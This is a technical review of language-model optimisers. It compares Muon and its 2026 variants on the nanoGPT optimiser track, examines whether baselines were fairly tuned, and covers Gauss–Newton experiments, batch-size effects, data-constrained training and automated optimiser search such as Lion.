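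The model has the shape of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 768. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 124 million parameters, while *EMA-Nesterov* (Yau, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 162 million. The figures differ because this model's input and output layers each have their own table of about 39 million numbers, while in the original GPT-2 they share one.

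A run of 3,250 steps covers 1.7 billion tokens, or about 10 per parameter using the higher parameter count. That is about half the Chinchilla amount, so the track tests optimisers in short runs, where Muon's lead tends to be largest.

Identical runs with different random seeds end with slightly different losses, so a contestant has to show that the average is reliably below the target. For n runs with an average loss of L, the rule is

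(3.28 − L) × √n ≥ 0.004

A single run therefore has to reach a loss of 3.276, but an average of eight runs only has to reach 3.2786. Individual runs vary by about 0.0013, so an average would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Near the end of Hu and colleagues' runs, the loss falls by about 0.0006 every ten steps, so chance moves an eight-run result by roughly eight steps, much less than a difference of 50 steps.

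### From AdamW to the current record

| Optimiser | Steps | Speedup over AdamW | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 1 | April 2026 |
| Muon, first settings | 3,600 | 1.56 | April 2026 |
| Muon, second settings | 3,500 | 1.61 | April 2026 |
| Muon, tuned | 3,325 | 1.69 | 2026 |
| Muon, retuned | 3,250 | 1.73 | By August 2026 |
| Aurora with a variant called Contra-Muon | 3,175 | 1.77 | 2026 |
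| KL-SOAP with Hyperball | 3,125 | 1.80 | 2026 |
| Muon with SOAP, weight averaging and other additions | 2,690 | 2.09 | By August 2026 |
| The same with two-speed momentum | 2,635 | 2.13 | August 2026 |

The last entry in the table is Hu and colleagues' submission. The record when they submitted it was 2,690 steps, a speedup of 1.21 times over the retuned Muon, and their submission brings the speedup to 1.23 times. AI agents have also worked on the track, and Prime Intellect, an AI company, lists one of the agents' combinations at 2,930 steps.

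These speedups don't account for the time or memory each step takes. The record uses SOAP, which needs far more memory than Muon and has to keep its eigenvectors up to date. A developer who cares about time or memory would gain less than the 1.21-times speedup suggests.

### Is the AdamW entry a fair baseline?

The 1.7-fold speedup from AdamW to Muon is larger than most of the careful measurements described above. Wen, Hall and colleagues found a speedup of about 1.3 times in small models and never more than 1.4 times. The AdamW entry explains at least part of the difference.

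*Leaderboard*, which includes the track's April baselines, lists AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0015, a weight decay of 0.1 and a warmup of 250 steps. Wen, Hall and colleagues preferred a learning rate of 0.008, about five times as high, for a model of 130 million parameters with batches of similar size. They also found that a much longer warmup helped AdamW in a somewhat larger model. The architectures differ, so 0.008 may not be right for the track, but 0.0015 looks low.

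The entry is also based on a single run, and published sources report different final losses for it. *Leaderboard* gives 3.274, which passes the test for one run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.2790, which does not pass.

Muon received far more attention. Better settings alone cut the steps it needed from 3,600 to 3,250, a speedup of 1.11 times. Between the entries at 3,500 and 3,250 steps, Muon's learning rate stayed at 0.025 while its weight decay rose from 0.0125 to 0.05, so much of that improvement may come from stronger decay. If tuning helped AdamW as much as it helped Muon, AdamW would need about 5,080 steps, and Muon's speedup over AdamW would be 1.56 times.

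An entry called AdamH gives firmer evidence. It uses Adam's update with the weight-size control described below, and it finished at 4,875 steps with a loss of 3.2741. That is 1.5 times as many steps as the retuned Muon took. A shorter AdamH run would probably have passed too, since 3.2741 is lower than the target requires. The ratio of 1.5 is therefore an upper limit for an Adam-style update on this track, and further tuning could bring it closer to the 1.3 that Wen, Hall and colleagues measured.

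Another example came in June 2026, when an undocumented setting in a Shampoo baseline changed the ranking. An optimiser's position on the leaderboard depends on its settings as well as its algorithm, and more people search for good settings for popular optimisers.

### Why the size of the weights matters

Modern transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. In many of these models, doubling every entry of a weight matrix hardly changes the loss, because the normalisation cancels the doubling. The loss depends mostly on the matrix's direction, meaning the proportions between its entries.

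If a weight matrix has size R (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), a step of length s turns it by an angle of about s/R. Learning therefore slows down as the weights grow, even if the learning rate stays the same.

Weight decay limits this growth. Suppose the optimiser's update has size U before multiplication by the learning rate η, and that it is mostly noise, so it points at right angles to the weights. Each step then adds η²U² to R², while weight decay removes about 2ηλR². The two balance when

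R = U √(η / 2λ)

The angle per step at that size is

ηU / R = √(2ηλ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the matrix turns by 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees, per step. This calculation ignores momentum, but Wen, Dang and colleagues also conclude from a fuller analysis that weight decay in such layers mainly sets how fast the direction changes, and that its effect depends mainly on the product ηλ.

This is an awkward way to set a speed, because the balance takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to develop. In the example that is 5,000 steps, more than a whole Muon run on the track. The angle also changes whenever an engineer adjusts η or λ.

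### Hyperball

Hyperball, the method that Wen, Dang and colleagues propose, fixes both sizes directly. It takes the update u from any optimiser and applies

W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(u))

where N divides a matrix by its size, and R is the size that the weight matrix had at the start of training. The inner part takes a step whose length is a fixed fraction η of the weights' own size. The outer part shrinks or stretches the result back to size R. If η is 0.01 and the update is at right angles to the weights, the matrix turns by about 0.01 radians. Weight decay is no longer needed for these matrices. The embeddings and the trainable scales inside the normalisation layers still use ordinary Adam, because their size carries information. Those trainable scales can also make up for the fixed size of the matrices, so the constraint need not limit what the network can represent.

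Wen, Dang and colleagues tested Hyperball on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, measuring token speedups against a curve fitted to AdamW's losses. Plain Muon's speedup was about 1.1 times at the largest size, as in the earlier comparison. Muon with Hyperball reached 1.2 to 1.3 times, and its lead grew as they lengthened the runs from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. This speedup is relative to AdamW, although the abstract describes it as a speedup over baselines with weight decay. The gain over plain Muon is smaller, at about 1.09 to 1.18 times.

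On the optimiser track, Hyperball helped Adam but hardly changed Muon.

| Base optimiser | With weight decay: steps (loss) | With Hyperball: steps (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 (3.2790) | 4,875 (3.2741) |
| Muon | 3,325 (3.2790) | 3,325 (3.2782) |
| NorMuon | 3,250 (3.2789) | 3,250 (3.2778) |

One explanation is that contributors had already found a good weight decay for Muon on this model, which left Hyperball little to correct. At 1.2 billion parameters, the baseline's decay may have been too strong, judging by Qiu and colleagues' rule for wide models. Some of Hyperball's advantage at that size may therefore be a tuning effect, like most of the gain from scaled weight decay. But Hyperball's lead grows in longer runs, which is also consistent with a real benefit that the track's runs are too short to show.

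Hyperball would be useful even if a perfect choice of weight decay could match it, because it avoids the search for that choice. Wen, Dang and colleagues varied the depth of a narrow model from 4 to 512 layers. The best learning rate changed by a factor of about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon, but only 1.4 with Hyperball, which is a single step (√2) on their search grid. With Hyperball, it also changed by a factor of 1.4 when they increased the width from 128 to 2,048. A developer could therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a larger one with little change.

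They also trained a 130-million-parameter model on up to 128 billion tokens, about 50 times the Chinchilla amount, and searched for the best learning rate at each run length. Muon had a lower loss with Hyperball than without it throughout. Curves fitted to the results level off at a loss of 3.065 with Hyperball and 3.079 without. These limits are hard to estimate, as the conflicting fits for AdamW and Muon showed, but the advantage does not seem to disappear with long training.

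The largest test is an 8-billion-parameter run by Marin, an open research project, on 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. If AdamW's loss was about 2.5, the improvement is equivalent to using 1.4 times the compute, by the usual rule of thumb. The researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand. The runs also differed in both base optimiser and weight control, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from Hyperball.

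Other groups, including Hägele and colleagues, have developed the same idea. Muown and AngularMuown are further variants of Muon that control the size of the weights.

### Longer memories for old gradients

Muon's momentum is a single running average in which the weight on each gradient shrinks by 5% per step. This rate is a compromise between reacting quickly and averaging out noise. Hu and colleagues instead use two averages, one fast and one slow, much as AdEMAMix does for AdamW. Their simplest version orthogonalises a mixture of the two. The weights shrink by 15% per step in the fast average and 2% in the slow one, so the average ages of the gradients are about 6 and 49 steps respectively.

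The slow average also reduces the noise caused by overshooting. When a step overshoots, the next gradient points partly backwards, and the one after that partly forwards again. A running average with coefficient β reduces a component that flips sign at every step to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its size, which is 8.1% for β = 0.85 and 0.76% for β = 0.985, the slow setting in the full version of the method.

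Switching to the two averages after step 1,000 cut the retuned Muon from 3,250 steps to 3,210, and the record from 2,690 to 2,635. A repeat of the second experiment on a different type of chip gave 2,645. Longer memory helps only if the optimiser still responds quickly to new gradients. When Hu and colleagues tried a single average with the same mean gradient age as the mixture, 30 steps, training took 2,775 steps, which was worse than the original record.

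*Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyMUON, an optimiser that goes further by retaining some influence from the entire run. Its slow average weights each gradient in proportion to its step number. After 9,000 steps, the weighted average age of the gradients is about 3,000 steps.

They tested whether such old gradients are still useful. They trained GPT-2 on one chosen batch at step 5,000, then made three copies of the run at step 7,500. They kept the batch's contribution to the slow average in the first copy, deleted it in the second, and replaced it with a fresh gradient for the same batch in the third. At step 10,000, the losses on that batch were 3.038, 3.048 and 3.025 respectively. The old gradient was therefore better than none but worse than a new one. They measured the loss only on this batch, so the result does not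 establish that long memory improves the model in general.

On the track, HyMUON reached the target in 3,200 steps, 50 fewer (1.5%) than the retuned Muon. The new momentum may account for only part of that gain, because the run also used a higher learning rate (0.030 instead of 0.025) and lowered its weight-decay coefficient along with the learning rate, as in Apte's scaled weight decay.

The same paper shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues report a loss of 2.777 with HyMUON and 2.903 with Muon. By the rule of thumb, that gap is equivalent to using 2.4 times the compute. But they took Muon's settings from another paper, including a learning rate of 0.0003, while they searched for good settings for HyMUON and ended with a learning rate of 0.03. Different scaling factors in the two versions of Muon could explain some of the hundredfold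 difference in learning rate, but the baseline was clearly less well tuned. Against the track's carefully tuned Muon, the same idea saved 1.5%.

Yau and colleagues average the movements of the weights instead of the gradients. Their method, EMA-Nesterov, wraps around any optimiser A:

xₜ₊₁ = A(xₜ + βmₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = γmₜ + (1 − γ)(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

Here x stands for the weights and m for a running average of their recent movements. Before each step, the method moves the weights a little further in the direction they have been going and computes the gradient there. Classical Nesterov acceleration does this using only the latest movement, which in neural networks is mostly side-to-side oscillation. Averaging over roughly 200 steps, with γ = 0.995, leaves the steady drift. Despite its name, Muon's "Nesterov momentum" only reweights gradients and doesn't move the weights before computing them.

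EMA-Nesterov reached the track's target about 6% faster than tuned Muon, and it also improved Aurora. Yau and colleagues report that it adds no time per step, because it needs no extra gradients, but it must store m, one more number per weight.

### MONA at 68 billion parameters

Few of these variants have reached the size at which developers train commercial models. One exception is MONA, from the Chinese technology company Meituan. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MONA*, change the gradient before it enters Muon's momentum:

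Aₜ = β_a Aₜ₋₁ + (1 − β_a)(Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)

G̃ₜ = Gₜ + αAₜ

The rest of the algorithm is Muon with Moonshot AI's scaling factor. The argument for the extra term is that the gradient changes quickly from step to step where the loss is sharply curved, so A carries some information about curvature and can steer the weights away from narrow valleys.

A can also be described more simply, as a constant times the difference between the newest gradient and a running average of the earlier ones. With a positive α, MONA therefore gives recent gradients more weight, which is nearly the opposite of what a slow average does. This makes it less obvious that curvature is the reason for any gain. As Li, Tan and colleagues present it, MONA stores three numbers per weight (the momentum, A and the previous gradient), compared with one for Muon and two for AdamW.

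The MONA experiments used mixture-of-experts models with 1 billion, 6 billion and 68 billion parameters, with 3 billion active in the largest. MONA had a lower loss than Muon on held-out text in the two smaller models, which were trained on about 400 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens. The table gives the largest model's average test scores after 700 billion tokens of a 1-trillion-token run.

| Tests | AdamW | Muon | MONA |
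|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, nine tests | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| Mostly programming and reasoning, twelve scores | 33.5 | 34.0 | 35.0 |

MONA's lead over Muon is about as large as Muon's lead over AdamW on the general tests, and twice as large on the others. It beat Muon on eight of the nine general tests, though most of the leads were no larger than the stated error of a single score. All three optimisers used the same learning rate, schedule and batch size, so better settings for Muon could close some of the gap. Li, Tan and colleagues do not convert the scores into a speedup, which would not be possible with scores from an unfinished run. The result is still encouraging evidence that a variant of Muon can help at 68 billion parameters.

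### Do the gains add up?

If ten methods each saved 5% and worked independently, together they would save 40%. Some methods do combine well. Hu and colleagues tested this directly with two of their changes, the two-speed momentum and a noise correction that takes smaller steps in rows and columns where the gradient is noisy. They trained eight runs of each combination. The noise correction lowered the final loss by 0.0040 on its own and by 0.0037 when added to the two-speed momentum.

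With three further adjustments to how the optimiser mixes the averages, the full method needed 3,085 steps, 5% fewer than the retuned Muon, but each step took 1.5% to 2.9% longer. In a timing test on one chip, the runs that reached the target averaged 8,228 seconds with the full method and 8,485 with Muon, making the full method only 3% faster.

The two-speed momentum also saved at least as many steps when added to the record (55) as when added to plain Muon (40), even though the record already combined SOAP with several other additions. This is the best evidence that researchers have not been rediscovering the same improvement under different names.

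Other gains overlap. Hyperball and EMA-Nesterov both improved Adam much more than they improved Muon. On a related nanoGPT benchmark, EMA-Nesterov lowered perplexity by 1.3 with Adam but by only 0.2 with Muon. Zhang and Lin also found that the corrections for uneven rows in different kinds of matrix largely fix the same fault. An improvement measured against AdamW therefore cannot simply be multiplied by Muon's speedup. It has to be tested with Muon, and preferably with the other additions a developer would use.

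Rohan Anil, who led earlier work on using Shampoo at large scale, claimed in June 2026 to have an unpublished optimiser with a further gain as large as Shampoo's. If the claim is true and the gain holds on top of current methods, it would exceed most of the individual improvements described here. But other researchers cannot test the optimiser until it is published, and how earlier speedups fared when retested is a reason not to count this one before then.

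### Does a small model predict large ones?

Muon is the best evidence that small contests can produce useful optimisers. Its original speedup on a small GPT-2 model held up well under retesting, and developers later used it to train models with a trillion parameters.

The evidence for later methods is thinner. Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison on a larger model, with 302 million parameters, and their method's lead over Muon in loss grew from 0.011 to 0.018. However, they halved the batch size and kept the number of steps the same, so the larger model was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter. Loss is still falling fast at that stage, so being slightly ahead in training can produce a large gap in loss. The result shows that the method works on a second model, but it is weak evidence that the speedup grows with model size.

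Useful improvements can also fail to show up on the track. NorMuon's entry needs 3,250 steps, no fewer than the retuned Muon, yet Zhang and Lin measured compute speedups of about 1.1 times for NorMuon in models with 1.4 and 6.4 billion parameters. Hyperball also has almost no effect on Muon on the track but a clear one at 1.2 billion parameters. Methods that keep training well behaved in wider models or longer runs have little to correct in a small model that many people have already tuned by hand.

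Contestants also fit their methods to this one task. Hu and colleagues' full method switches on at step 750 of a 3,250-step run, and other entries use different settings for different layers and phases of training. Yau and colleagues found that the best settings for EMA-Nesterov shift as models grow from 60 million to 350 million parameters, with larger models needing longer averages and smaller moves ahead. The shifts were regular enough for them to recommend defaults, and the method still improved Muon at 1 billion parameters. But a developer who copied every constant from the current record into a large run would be much less likely to keep its full 1.21-fold speedup.

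## How far are current optimisers from the best possible?

Nobody has established how much text or computation a perfect optimiser would save. The closest anyone has come is an October 2025 experiment in which an idealised method needed 5.4 times fewer weight updates than SOAP, but only with very large batches. At ordinary batch sizes, SOAP did about as well.

### Curvature and Newton's step

Second-order methods use both the slope of the loss and its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½(100x² + y²). At x = y = 1, the slopes are 100 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent brings x to its best value, zero, in one step but only moves y to 0.99, and y needs about 460 steps to get within 0.01 of zero. A much higher learning rate would make x diverge. Newton's method divides each slope by its curvature, 100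 for x and 1 for y, so both weights reach zero in one step.

In a real model the curvature of one weight depends on the others, so the method needs a whole matrix, the Hessian H. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. Newton's step is

w ← w − H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient. For a model with N weights, H has N² entries. At 150 million weights that is 2.25 × 10¹⁶ numbers, or 90 petabytes in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Solving for the step directly takes on the order of N³ operations, about 3 × 10²⁴, which is as much as the entire training run of Kimi K2.

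Newton's method also has a problem that more memory wouldn't fix. Where the loss curves downwards, the curvature is negative, and dividing the gradient by it makes the step go uphill.

### What the Gauss–Newton approximation keeps

The loss depends on the weights in two stages. The weights determine the model's output scores for each possible next token, and those scores determine the loss. The Hessian splits accordingly:

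H = JᵀSJ + (a term from the curvature of the scores)

J lists how each score changes with each weight, and S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is only the first term. It treats the scores as linear in the weights, so it keeps the curvature of the loss but drops the curvature of the model. For the loss used in language modelling, G never has negative curvature.

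A model with one weight shows the difference between Newton's method and Gauss–Newton. Let its output be w², let the loss be ½(w² − 1)², and start at w = 0.4, where the loss is 0.35. The slope is −0.67, so w should increase. The full curvature is negative (−1.04), so Newton's step goes the wrong way, to w = −0.25, where the loss is 0.44. The Gauss–Newton curvature is 0.64, so its step goes in the right direction, but it overshoots to w = 1.45, where the loss is 0.61. Half that step lands at w = 0.93, where the loss is 0.01. A line search tries several fractions of a step and keeps the best.

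*Error whitening* (2026) argues that the Gauss–Newton matrix G behaves better than the Hessian H, so Gauss–Newton is a method in its own right and not a substitute for Newton's method that needs less compute.

### The experiment

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon can all be seen as rough approximations to this kind of step that take less computation. To find out how much the approximations lose, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues trained models with 45 million and 150 million parameters using the full Gauss–Newton matrix, without trying to reduce the computation required (*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, 2025).

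They never built G. The Gauss–Newton step is the change d in the weights that minimises

gᵀd + ½dᵀGd

and an ordinary optimiser can look for that minimum, because computing G times a vector only takes passes through the model. In the 150-million-parameter model, one update with a batch of 240 million tokens went as follows:

1. Hold the current weights fixed, and replace the model with its linear approximation around them and the loss with a quadratic.
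2. Run Muon on this simplified problem, going through the batch in pieces of 131,072 tokens. That makes about 1,830 Muon steps.
3. Do a line search on the true loss, trying five fractions of the proposed change, from the whole of it down to a quarter.
4. Update the real model. Start the next inner loop from the full proposed change, not the shortened one, which the researchers found helped.

The table compares methods by the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.25 after a short warmup with AdamW. Each existing optimiser used a batch so large that enlarging it further would hardly reduce the number of steps. The last column shows the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

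| Method | Batch (tokens) | Steps to a loss of 3.25 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Gauss–Newton, layer by layer | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | About 860 | About 35 billion |

Another variant used the exact loss on the linearised model instead of a quadratic approximation, and performed about the same. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from curvature rather than higher-order terms of the loss.

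### What "5.4 times fewer" means

The 5.4-fold speedup over SOAP is in serial steps, at batches far beyond the critical batch size. The Chinchilla amount of text for this model is 3 billion tokens. The Gauss–Newton run used more than four times that amount and the SOAP run used 23 times that amount, so nobody short of text or computation would train this way.

When Abreu and colleagues gave every method the same 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss–Newton performed similarly with batches of up to about 4 million tokens, and Gauss–Newton did better only with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in about 20 updates, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached a lower loss, 3.40, on the same amount of text with batches of 1.2 million tokens.

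The experiment's design also makes a saving in tokens unlikely. The inner loop runs Muon with small batches on an approximation of the loss. Muon with the same small batches on the real loss should do at least as well, and the researchers treat its result as the best their method could achieve.

The 54 updates did not save time either. Each one contains about 1,830 Muon steps that must run one after another. That makes nearly 99,000 steps in total, the same number that ordinary Muon would take to process 13 billion tokens in batches of the same size. The code also ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training. The training run would be short only if someone found a way to compute each update quickly or to spread that work over many chips.

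Muon's figure of 16 times as many steps is probably too high. The researchers took its settings from runs of 3 billion tokens, which last only about 75 steps at that batch size, and reused them for a run more than ten times as long. They searched further over learning rates for SOAP and Gauss–Newton, but not for Muon. Neither Muon nor SOAP used weight decay in the 150-million-parameter model, although other studies found that it helps Muon considerably in long runs.

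The experiment's 54 is a target for practical methods, but a better method could beat it. The inner loop did not solve for the step exactly, and a different use of curvature might work better than G⁻¹.

Large batches are also less unusual than they seem here. Khona and colleagues used them to train multi-billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens, though the critical batch size is higher in runs that long. A developer with enough chips to use batches well above the critical size would benefit from an optimiser that still made good use of the extra data in each batch.

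### Solving one layer at a time

The most encouraging result in the table is from the version that needed 78 steps. It solves for each layer's update separately, with all the other layers held fixed, and then combines the updates in one line search. Ignoring how layers interact raised the number of steps by a factor of only 1.4, and SOAP still needed 3.7 times as many steps as this version.

The result suggests that most of the gap comes from how practical optimisers handle curvature within a layer, rather than from ignoring interactions between layers. That would mean Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, which already treat each weight matrix on its own, can improve without modelling those interactions.

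Even for one layer, the exact curvature matrix is far too large to use. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has 2.4 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 5.6 trillion entries. The usual shortcut, K-FAC, replaces the curvature matrix with two smaller ones that have 10 million entries in total, A for correlations between the layer's inputs and B for correlations between the gradients at its outputs. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* reports that real gradients departed from the K-FAC assumption by 15–20%, with a negligible effect on the update. The paper uses this finding to halve the memory SOAP needs for its existing performance, but this does not close the gap to Gauss–Newton.

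### Practical attempts to use more curvature

Several optimisers published in 2026 add curvature information to Muon. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (Du and Su, 2026) estimates curvature only from a layer's inputs. It multiplies the gradient by (ZZᵀ)⁻¹, where Z holds those inputs, before computing the polar factor. Curvature is high in directions where the inputs are large, because a small change in the weights there alters the output a lot, and the multiplication reduces the influence of those directions.

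Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond the Matrix Sign*, use both sides. Muon's step D is the one that lowers the loss fastest for a given largest singular value ρ. Their method, Quadratic Spectral Descent (QSD), adds a penalty for curvature, and minimises

⟨M, D⟩ + (η/2)⟨D, BDA⟩

under the same limit on D, where M is the momentum. It finds an approximate solution with three polar factors per step instead of one, starting from the previous step's answer.

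When the curvature lines up with the singular directions of the momentum, the exact solution gives a direction with singular value g and curvature κ a step of g/(ηκ), capped at ρ. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1, the values of ηκ are 6 and 1 respectively, and ρ is 1, then the strong direction gets a step of 0.5 and the weak one a step of 1. Wu and colleagues' measurements also favoured shorter steps along the strongest directions, but here they follow from the curvature instead of a fixed rule.

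| Method | Model | Speedup over Muon in tokens | Speedup over Muon in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton–Muon | GPT-2 speedrun model | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| QSD | 124 million | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| QSD | 350 million | 1.14 | 1.07 |

In a direct comparison at 124 million parameters, the average final loss over three runs was 3.332 for Muon, 3.327 for NorMuon, 3.324 for Newton–Muon and 3.316 for QSD. These gains are useful, and about as large as those from evening out the rows of tall matrices, but QSD's inventors ran the comparison and the models were small. The evidence for Go-MUON, a related method, is weaker still. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) reports training losses 0.4% and 3.7% lower than Muon's on two small character-level text sets.

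QSD's tests don't show how much of the 5.4-fold gap it can close, because they used batches of 512 sequences, and at ordinary batch sizes even full Gauss–Newton did no better than SOAP. A better test would run QSD with batches of 40 million tokens or more, where using curvature seems to help most.

### Why curvature helps more with large batches

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, explain the link with a simple model in which the loss is a quadratic and every gradient contains noise that shrinks as the batch grows. In the two-weight example, Newton's method takes steps along y that are 100 times as long as gradient descent's, which also multiplies the noise along y by 100. This noise can outweigh the faster progress when batches are small, but speed matters more when they are large, because there is little noise and there are few steps in which to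 make progress.

Changing the batch size can provably reverse the ranking of two optimisers. For any sufficiently large amount of data, there is a two-weight problem on which gradient descent beats Newton's method when both use batches of one example, but loses when both use the whole data set as a single batch. This holds even if each method uses its best learning rate and momentum.

The ranking of real optimisers also changed with batch size. On the modded-nanoGPT optimiser track, with 1.7 billion tokens and separate tuning at every batch size, SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012 in loss. At 2 million tokens Shampoo was best, with Muon 0.004 behind and SOAP 0.021. Abreu and colleagues did not test Shampoo, so SOAP may not have been the strongest existing optimiser at their batch sizes. If so, the true gap is smaller than 5.4.

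In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues switched a Muon run from batches of 128,000 tokens to 2 million, which raised the loss. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved directions, out of about 85 million. For most of the run, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the increase in loss over the next 8% of training, whereas doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. Late in training, keeping the small-batch updates made no significant difference. The results suggest that an optimiser needing less compute might get gains from accurate curvature in only a tiny number of directions, although finding those directions itself took a lot of compute.

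### How far one step can reach

The quadratic describes the loss only near the current weights, so even a perfect solver would have to stop and start again with a new quadratic. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how long the quadratic stays accurate. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens with Adam, saved a copy after each tenth of the run, and continued training from each copy on the Gauss–Newton quadratic instead of the real loss.

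With batches of about a million tokens, the quadratic fitted a tenth of the way through training predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for only 0.3% of the run, or 9 million tokens. The one fitted halfway through stayed that accurate for 1.9% of the run, and the one fitted at 90% did so until the end of training. With smaller batches, the early quadratics were even less reliable.

Better solvers may help a lot late in training, when one quadratic approximates the loss over a long stretch. Early on, the quadratic soon goes out of date, so an optimiser has to keep remeasuring the loss landscape, and solving the old quadratic more accurately would not help. This limit applies to the path Adam takes, and another optimiser could follow one on which the approximation lasts longer.

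### Is there a theoretical limit?

No one has proved a limit on how much an optimiser could save when training a real language model. For a simplified problem, Volkova and colleagues split the loss into a floor set by the unpredictability of the data, an error from the model's limited size, and an error from unfinished optimisation, which is the only part an optimiser can reduce.

The curve fitted to Wen and colleagues' AdamW runs at 1.2 billion parameters gives a rough idea of how much loss a better optimiser could remove. At a Chinchilla ratio of 1, AdamW's loss was 0.240 above the level that the curve approaches with unlimited text, which is extrapolated from four runs. Muon's loss was 0.019 lower than AdamW's, or 8% of that gap. An optimiser that removed half of the gap would match AdamW trained on about four times as many tokens. No optimiser could remove all of it, because a model cannot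 learn facts from text it has not read, and nobody knows how much is removable.

Theoretical work offers more evidence on whether better optimisers change the rate at which loss falls with data. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) studied a single layer that learns to imitate a fixed one. They split its loss into a part that falls as the weights grow and a part that falls as the weights turn in the right direction. With plain gradient descent, both parts fell roughly as the number of steps to the power −1/3. With Adam, the first part fell faster (exponent −0.48) and the second much more slowly (exponent −0.08).

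Once the learning rate was tuned for each amount of data, the difference in exponent disappeared, and the best loss fell as the amount of data to the power −1/3 for all seven optimisers, including Muon. In this model, a better optimiser lowers the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent.

A constant-factor improvement can still be valuable. If loss falls as D^(−1/3), halving the loss at every D is equivalent to having eight times as much data. The result covers only one layer, and none of the seven optimisers uses full curvature. There is also some contrary evidence from real language models. Ferbach and colleagues report that ADANA, an optimiser that changes its momentum on a schedule, reached a compute speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW, and its advantage grew with model size.

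### When text is scarce and computation is not

All these comparisons assume a supply of fresh text. Computing power is growing much faster than the amount of text on the web, so developers may increasingly have to train on the same text many times. The benefit of a faster optimiser is then less clear, because a model that fits its training text sooner may also start to memorise it sooner.

The known gains in this setting are large, but they don't come from new optimisers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and allowed unlimited computation. Repeating the data and enlarging the model eventually made the results worse. Raising weight decay to 30 times the usual value gave much better results, and combining several models into an ensemble improved them further. Together with larger models and more repetition, these changes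 reached a loss that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match. A single model an eighth of the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

That is a far larger saving in data than Muon's 1.1 to 1.4 times over AdamW, though the two figures measure different things. It also shows that the usual recipe leaves much of the information in a small data set unused. It is unknown whether a better optimiser could extract more of it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for instance, defines the best attainable loss for a given class of optimiser, so its framework treats the class as fixed.

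Better optimisers may help most here by reducing the number of updates that must run one after another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best results with unlimited computation can require so many of these updates that training would take too long. More chips do not solve this unless the optimiser can use larger batches without losing quality. Gauss–Newton did this well on fresh text, but the repeated-data study used only AdamW. The gains from large batches might not carry over to repeated text, where noise from small batches could help to prevent memorisation.

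## Can AI systems find better optimisers by automated search?

AI systems can find better optimisers by automated search, but so far they have mostly done so by combining and retuning methods that people had already invented. In May 2026 coding agents beat the human record on the nanoGPT optimiser track by 2%. In August a stronger model, working without internet access, came within 5% of a newer human record. Neither experiment produced a fundamentally new method. Lion, the best-known update rule found by automated search, dates from 2023. In language models it saves memory more reliably than computation.

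### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote optimisers as short programs and improved them by artificial evolution. Each program could use 45 mathematical functions and store two numbers per weight, as AdamW does. The search worked as follows:

1. Fill a population of 1,000 programs with copies of AdamW.
2. Pick two programs at random and copy the better one.
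3. Insert, delete or alter a statement in the copy at random.
4. Train a small model with the new program, add the program to the population and remove the oldest one.

The search needed AdamW as a starting point. The best of two million programs drawn at random was still much worse than AdamW. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing because the rest were equivalent to earlier ones. A test took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

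Some programs did well only on the small test tasks. As a search went on, scores on those tasks kept rising while scores on a task about 500 times larger started to fall, and in half of the searches this happened early. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that lost to the baseline. They also simplified the winner by hand, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful. This left:

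uₜ = sign(0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1gₜ)

mₜ = 0.99mₜ₋₁ + 0.01gₜ

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ(uₜ + λwₜ₋₁)

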